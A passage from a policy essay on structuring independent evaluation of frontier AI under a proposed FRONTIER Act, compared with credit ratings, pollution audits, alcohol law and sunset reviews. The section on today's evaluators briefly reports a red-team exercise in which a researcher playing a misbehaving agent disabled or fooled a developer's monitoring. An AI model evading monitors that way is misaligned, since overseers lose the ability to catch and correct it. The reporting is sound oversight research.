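Credit ratings also show how hard it is to stop clients from choosing their own evaluators. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate some complex securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

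### Four ways to organise AI evaluation

The evidence suggests that who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who checks the work matter more than the number of evaluators. Four designs differ on these points, and each would create its own group of defenders.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who could try to block its replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer | The developer | Developers with lenient IVOs, and the IVOs themselves |
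| Assignment and a levy | The regulator | All covered developers, through a common fund | Evaluators with guaranteed work |
| Public testing | The government runs the tests itself | Taxpayers or a levy | The testing body and its supporters in government |
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer | Private regulators, and developers that have adapted to their systems |

Under a levy, developers might pay in proportion to their spending on AI. If evaluations cost $180 million a year and one developer accounted for a fifth of all covered spending, it would pay $36 million whatever its evaluator found. The evaluator would depend on the regulator for its next assignment, so it would have less reason to please the developer.

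American rules make auditors only partly independent of the companies they audit. In 2002, after several accounting scandals, Congress created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. A levy pays for this oversight, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

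Under assignment, an evaluator that cannot lose a client has something like an alcohol wholesaler's exclusive territory, and would have reason to fight any rule that threatened that position. The regulator could reduce this risk by making assignments temporary and giving more work to evaluators whose results held up when rechecked. Making the assignments at random, as Gujarat's software does, would also make it harder for an administration to send its harshest evaluator to a company it disliked.

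Government testers have no clients. They are salaried, like the clerks in the 1933 plan for state liquor shops, so they have no fees to lose if they report bad results. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 because it believed that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems."

Gujarat's board had about 20,000 plants to monitor. A public AI evaluator would have only a handful of leading developers, so it might manage with a fairly small staff if it could hire people with the right skills. But a government that wanted to please AI companies could cut the evaluator's budget or ignore its findings. Britain's institute also has no power to make companies use its tests, so developers could weaken it by withholding access. Public testing is probably the easiest of the four designs for a government to dismantle, whether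 or not it has a good reason to.

### Could private regulators answer for results?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose a more ambitious use of competition, which they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch between them.

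The private regulators could write rules, monitor their clients and, with government authorisation, collect fines. They might also build software that checks a client's systems automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in such tools, and they doubt governments would build the tools themselves.

Under the proposal, every licensed private regulator would have to meet the government's targets. Competition for clients is meant to be only on cost and efficiency, not on how well regulators protect the public. The government would audit results and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that fell short. It might also limit each regulator's market share, so that clients would have others to turn to if it removed a bad one.

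New York's garages also had licences and a public standard to enforce, yet they competed for customers by being lenient when the government didn't check them closely enough. Hadfield and Clark's design depends on the government being able to detect such leniency.

That is feasible for car accidents because they happen often enough to count, but it is much harder for AI catastrophes. Suppose one private regulator keeps its client's annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, while a worse regulator lets its client's risk reach 1 percent. After ten years, there is still about a 90 percent chance that neither client has had a catastrophe, in which case their records would look identical.

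The government would therefore have to test the regulators' work in other ways. Hadfield and Clark suggest, for instance, that officials could try to break into drones whose security a private regulator had approved. Officials could similarly try to steal a model's weights or get past its safeguards. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply trusted testing methods. A market of private evaluators therefore seems to need a capable public evaluator as well.

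Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to operate in many countries, which could make them hard to replace. A firm that had spent heavily on monitoring tools and built them into its clients' systems would have the money and a strong reason to defend its position. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee, though the proposal would bring Anthropic costs as well as benefits.

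Competition may do more to keep methods up to date than to keep evaluators honest. The studies of Gujarat and New York don't test this, because the authorities there prescribed how to measure pollution. If developers could switch evaluators, evaluators would have a good reason to create faster or cheaper tests. The regulator could preserve some of this incentive under random assignment by giving more work to evaluators whose tests found problems that others had missed.

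### Today's evaluators

A few organisations do much of the outside evaluation of frontier developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

Evaluation can require close access to a developer. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, according to METR (2026). The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

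METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October 2025, a review of a newer sabotage report in March 2026 (METR, 2026), and a review of the risks from AI automating research in May 2026 (METR, 2026). When Anthropic revised the two 2026 reports, METR reviewed the new versions too and published the differences between its reviews.

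In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

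An evaluator that works closely with a developer can therefore still criticise it in public. But METR works under a voluntary arrangement, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how an IVO would act if it needed a developer's fees to pay its staff. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, which may be a reason to give evaluators a legal right of access regardless of who pays them.

### Are there enough qualified people?

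Nobody seems to have counted how many people could fully assess a frontier developer. Demand for them is rising quickly because the six companies that signed the September accord are supposed to hire external auditors by the end of December.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that evaluators' staff who used to work for AI developers may still have a financial interest in those companies. It suggests requiring such staff to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off evaluators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

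Selling shares removes an obvious conflict of interest without reducing the number of specialists much. A limit on industry staff could reduce it more. If an IVO needed 40 specialists and only a quarter could legally come from AI companies, it would have to find the other 30 in universities, government and nonprofits. Several IVOs would soon be competing for the same people. The limit could start high and fall as more people trained outside the industry.

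Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. With only two or three IVOs, rotation would pass developers back and forth between the same few firms. Each developer would still get a fresh look, but an IVO might hesitate to embarrass another IVO that would soon be reviewing its work.

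Each change of evaluator also uses up scarce time. If a new team needs three months to learn a developer's systems, a team replaced every year would spend a quarter of its time learning, while one replaced every three years would spend about a twelfth. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to understand a client.

Rechecking evaluators' work takes fewer people than rotating evaluators, because a public team can repeat a small sample of tests without learning everything about each developer. While evaluators are scarce, assigning the few that exist and rechecking part of their work looks more practical than creating a market with many competitors.

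## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews keep rules tied to their purpose?

Any way of organising AI evaluation gives somebody a reason to defend it. Legislators who worry about this can set a date for looking at the law again, and they have four main tools:

- An *expiry clause* ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A *scheduled review* makes somebody study a rule and report on it, but the rule stays in force whatever the report finds.
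- An *abolition clause* closes an agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it.
- A *lapsing emergency power* lets an official act at once, but the action ends within weeks or months unless the official justifies it again.

The tools differ most in what happens if nobody acts. An expiry clause ends the rule, while a scheduled review leaves it in force. A clause that abolishes an agency is easy to misread, because closing the agency doesn't repeal the laws it enforces.

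### The Texas review

Texas law sets a date for abolishing its alcohol agency, the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission. A 2019 bill moved that date from 2019 to 2031. Before each abolition date, the Sunset Commission, which has ten legislators and two public members, reviews the agency. The Sunset Commission's staff make recommendations, its members vote on them, and the legislature decides which to enact.

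The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission Sunset Staff Report with Final Results* (2019) records what happened at each stage. The staff wrote that the alcohol code had become so complicated because the legislature had added exceptions piecemeal, often "in response to powerful industry groups seeking to protect their own interests."

| Subject | Staff position, 2018 | Outcome, 2019 |
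|---|---|---|
| The agency | Continue it | Continued for 12 years |
| Licence types | Merge many and abolish obsolete ones | Cut from 75 to 36 |
| Beer sold to retailers | Allow short-term credit | Cash only, now for ale as well |
| Penalties | Let the agency choose between a fine and a suspension | Businesses keep the choice |
| Collecting import tax at the border | Costs more than it is worth | Kept, with a report on making it pay for itself |
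| Small brewers' take-home sales | No recommendation | About a case per customer per day |
| Liquor shops per owner | No recommendation | Limit raised from 5 to 250 |
| The three tiers | Not evaluated | Unchanged |

The review halved the number of licence types and ended a duplicate system for approving beer labels. Texas reviewed 32 public bodies in the same two years, and the legislature adopted the "vast majority" of the proposed changes, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2018–2019* (2019).

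But the staff did not examine whether Texas should have three tiers. They thought a complete overhaul of the code would raise policy questions "not appropriate for a Sunset review." The Sunset Commission proposed a further study of the code, due in 2022, but excluded changes to the three tiers from its scope. The legislature dropped the proposed study.

The threat of abolishing the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission was never likely to prompt a review of whether the rules still served their purpose. If the agency had closed, the rules on who may own a bar or supply a shop would have stayed in the code, with no specialist agency to enforce them. In *Comments of the Wholesale Beer Distributors of Texas on Sunset Staff Recommendations*, Spilman (2018) told the Sunset Commission that beer wholesalers strongly supported keeping the agency. Staff had also recommended keeping it in an earlier review,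 the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission* (1992).

The deadline did help people who wanted other changes from the legislature, because they could attach them to the bill that had to pass to keep the agency open. The take-home sales for small brewers and the higher limit on liquor shops both became law this way.

### Takeaway cocktails

The pandemic provided the opposite test, whether a temporary rule ends on schedule. Before 2020, only Florida and Mississippi let bars and restaurants sell takeaway cocktails, with limits. By August 2020, at least 33 states and the District of Columbia temporarily allowed them, according to *Number of states allowing to-go cocktails has surged from 2 to 33* (Durbin, 2020). Restaurants with closed dining rooms said the sales let them rehire staff and pay rent.

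Six years later, 33 states and the District of Columbia have made takeaway cocktails permanently legal, according to The Daily Pour's *New Jersey Becomes 33rd State to Permanently Allow Cocktails To-Go*. The two groups of 33 don't match exactly, but few states seem to have permanently restored the ban. New York let its permission lapse in 2021 and now has a temporary one that runs until April 2030. North Carolina's order also expired in 2021, but the state later legalised the drinks permanently, according to Fox Business' *North Carolina legalizes to-go cocktails permanently*.

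The restaurant and spirits industries campaigned for these laws. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Annual Economic Briefing* lists permanent laws in Nevada and Vermont among the trade association's policy wins for 2025. The laws also had broad support among legislators. Illinois made its law permanent in July 2026 after one chamber passed it unanimously and the other by 104 to 6, Food On Demand (2026) reports.

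Takeaway cocktails were easy to agree on partly because they threatened no one in the three tiers. A restaurant in a licence state still bought its tequila from a wholesaler. Higgs wrote about government powers that outlast a crisis. The freedom to sell takeaway cocktails outlasted one for a similar reason, because organised businesses had come to rely on it.

California's permission was due to end on December 31, 2026, and a bill proposed extending it for five years. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 2663* (2026) lists eleven supporters, including the restaurant association that sponsored the bill, and no opponents. Committee staff suggested a three-year extension instead, so that the legislature could check sooner whether the safeguards worked. The Assembly approved the amended bill 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2663* (2026), and it became law in September.

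The legislature had some evidence that the permission was safe. An analysis in the California Assembly's file on *AB 2663* (2026) notes that the state's alcohol department had received relatively few complaints, although the rule applied to more than 35,000 licensees. But complaints are a poor measure of drunk driving or underage drinking, and neither analysis gives any figures on those. California may well have been right to keep the rule, but the expiry date forced another vote without requiring anyone to measure the harm.

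Some renewals are even more routine. In 2025 California extended an expiring law on advertising glassware until 2029 in the same bill that created up to ten restaurant licences in a single county (California ABC, 2025).

### Does expiry work elsewhere?

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they will know more when they vote again. His argument fits AI well, but it assumes that new information arrives before the vote and that legislators use it.

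State sunset reviews give only modest support to the idea that expiry dates and scheduled reviews keep rules tied to their purpose. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most other states soon copied it, though several later abandoned theirs. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, 2015) found eight cases in about forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation, which is very few even if many licences deserve to survive.

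American surveillance law is a more encouraging case. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress gave the government new powers in the Patriot Act and set sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005. It later made fourteen of them permanent. Section 215, which let the government demand business records, kept an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress kept the power but banned the bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress and the president failed to agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed.

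The expiry date gave critics leverage because a leak had shown how the government was using the power. Earlier renewals, when the public knew much less, changed little.

Expiry dates might also discourage lobbying by making a privilege worth less, but only if people expect the rule to end. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a wholesale licence that earns its owner an extra $100,000 a year is worth $1.25 million if the rule lasts forever and about $399,000 if it will certainly end after five years. If investors expect a 90 percent chance of renewal every five years, the licence is worth about $1.03 million, and the owner has nearly as much reason to lobby for the rule as if it were permanent.

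### What lapses under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives puts its strictest time limits on emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model with a provisional order on July 1, 2028, the order would lapse by August 15 at the latest. The Secretary couldn't replace it with another provisional order based on the same facts.

If the Secretary issued a final order on August 5, it would lapse on November 3. To renew it for up to 90 more days, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on the facts at that time, publish the renewal and send it to four congressional committees. Keeping the model suspended for a full year after the final order would take four renewals.

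This is a good use of expiry because a developer losing money would challenge a weak renewal, and the facts could change a lot in 90 days, for instance if the developer fixed the flaw. But the order could be renewed any number of times, and the official who issued it would decide whether to renew it.

The rest of the bill has weaker checks.

| Part of the July bill | Scheduled check | If nobody acts |
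|---|---|---|
| Provisional emergency order | Lapses within 45 days | The order ends |
| Final emergency order | Lapses after 90 days | The order ends |
| Minimum rules for safety frameworks | Yearly review by the Under Secretary | The rules stay |
| IVO market | Yearly GAO report | The scheme stays |
| IVO licensing and immunity | No expiry date | Both stay |
| Ban on new state duties | No expiry date | The ban stays |

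The bill therefore sets stricter time limits on orders against a single model than on the arrangements most likely to harden. A suspended developer would fight to get its model back even without an expiry clause, but few people would have a similar reason to challenge an IVO's immunity from lawsuits.

The GAO report is also narrow. It covers the market for IVOs, but the bill doesn't require GAO to examine whether their assessments find dangers or make models safer. Congress could therefore receive ten favourable reports about a competitive, independent market without learning whether the assessments were useful.

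### The three-year freeze

The expiry clause in the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June applied to the bill's limits on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office gave the example of a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

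The time limit didn't satisfy AI safety groups. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. The group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

Carson had reason to doubt that the freeze would end after three years. Like permission to sell takeaway cocktails, it would have relieved businesses of a burden, and they would have grown used to it. Developers that had built their compliance systems around a single national rule would have asked Congress for more time. These developers would have met stronger opposition than the restaurants did, since more than 200 state legislators had already signed a letter against the provision.

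Even so, an expiry date would have put the burden of winning an extension on the developers. If Congress had deadlocked at the end of the three years, states would have regained their powers. The July bill's ban on new state duties was narrower but had no end date, so a deadlock would have left it in place.

### Could an expiry date kill a rule that works?

The same logic makes expiry dangerous for safety rules. Opponents of a permanent law need majorities in both chambers and, usually, the president's signature to repeal it, but they can end an expiring law by blocking its renewal in one chamber or persuading the president to veto the renewal. If a safety law expired in 2027, for example, Trump could end it with a veto even if Democrats controlled Congress.

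Frequent renewals add to the risk that a law will lapse. If supporters have an 80 percent chance of winning each vote, a law that needs renewing every three years has about a 41 percent chance of lasting beyond year twelve, because supporters must win four votes. On Texas's twelve-year cycle, they would have to win only one, so the law's chance would be 80 percent.

A renewal can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the law itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they warn each other about threats. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay the act's long-term renewal.

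Safety rules are also harder to defend because nobody sees the catastrophes they prevent. Opponents can describe an AI law that prevented one as a needless expense. A restaurant owner, by contrast, can tell legislators exactly how much revenue takeaway cocktails bring in.

One response is to stagger the expiry dates. If every part of an AI law expired on the same day, IVOs could refuse to support renewing the assessment duty unless Congress also renewed their immunity. Separate dates would let legislators vote on each part on its merits but would also give lobbyists more votes to contest, so staggering makes sense for only a few provisions.

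Independent reviewers could help too, if they are allowed to question the whole arrangement. The Texas staff were independent enough to criticise industry influence, but they still left out the three tiers. Congress could instruct the GAO to examine whether developers need IVOs at all, and give it access to the results of government rechecks. The GAO could compare the dangers that IVOs found with those discovered in other ways. A critical report would give reformers some of the leverage that Snowden's leak gave critics of section 215.

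The most promising reply is to give different parts of the law different defaults. In alcohol law, a legislature could keep the ban on tied houses permanently but let the requirement to use a wholesaler, or the wholesaler's protection from dismissal, expire unless renewed. If the legislature deadlocked, brewers still couldn't buy up bars, but wholesalers would lose whichever of these protections had expired.

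The FRONTIER Act could work the same way. The largest developers would always have to get an outside assessment of their catastrophic risks, but the licensed IVOs' immunity and their exclusive right to provide that assessment would expire after perhaps five years. Unless Congress renewed them, government testers or other qualified evaluators could then do the work. IVOs would know the expiry date before they invested, which would weaken any later claim for compensation.

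The fallback would have to be at least as strict as the system it replaced, or developers would lobby Congress to do nothing. The government would also need to hire and train its own testers before the IVOs' privileges ended. Otherwise, developers would still have a duty to be assessed but might find nobody able to assess them.
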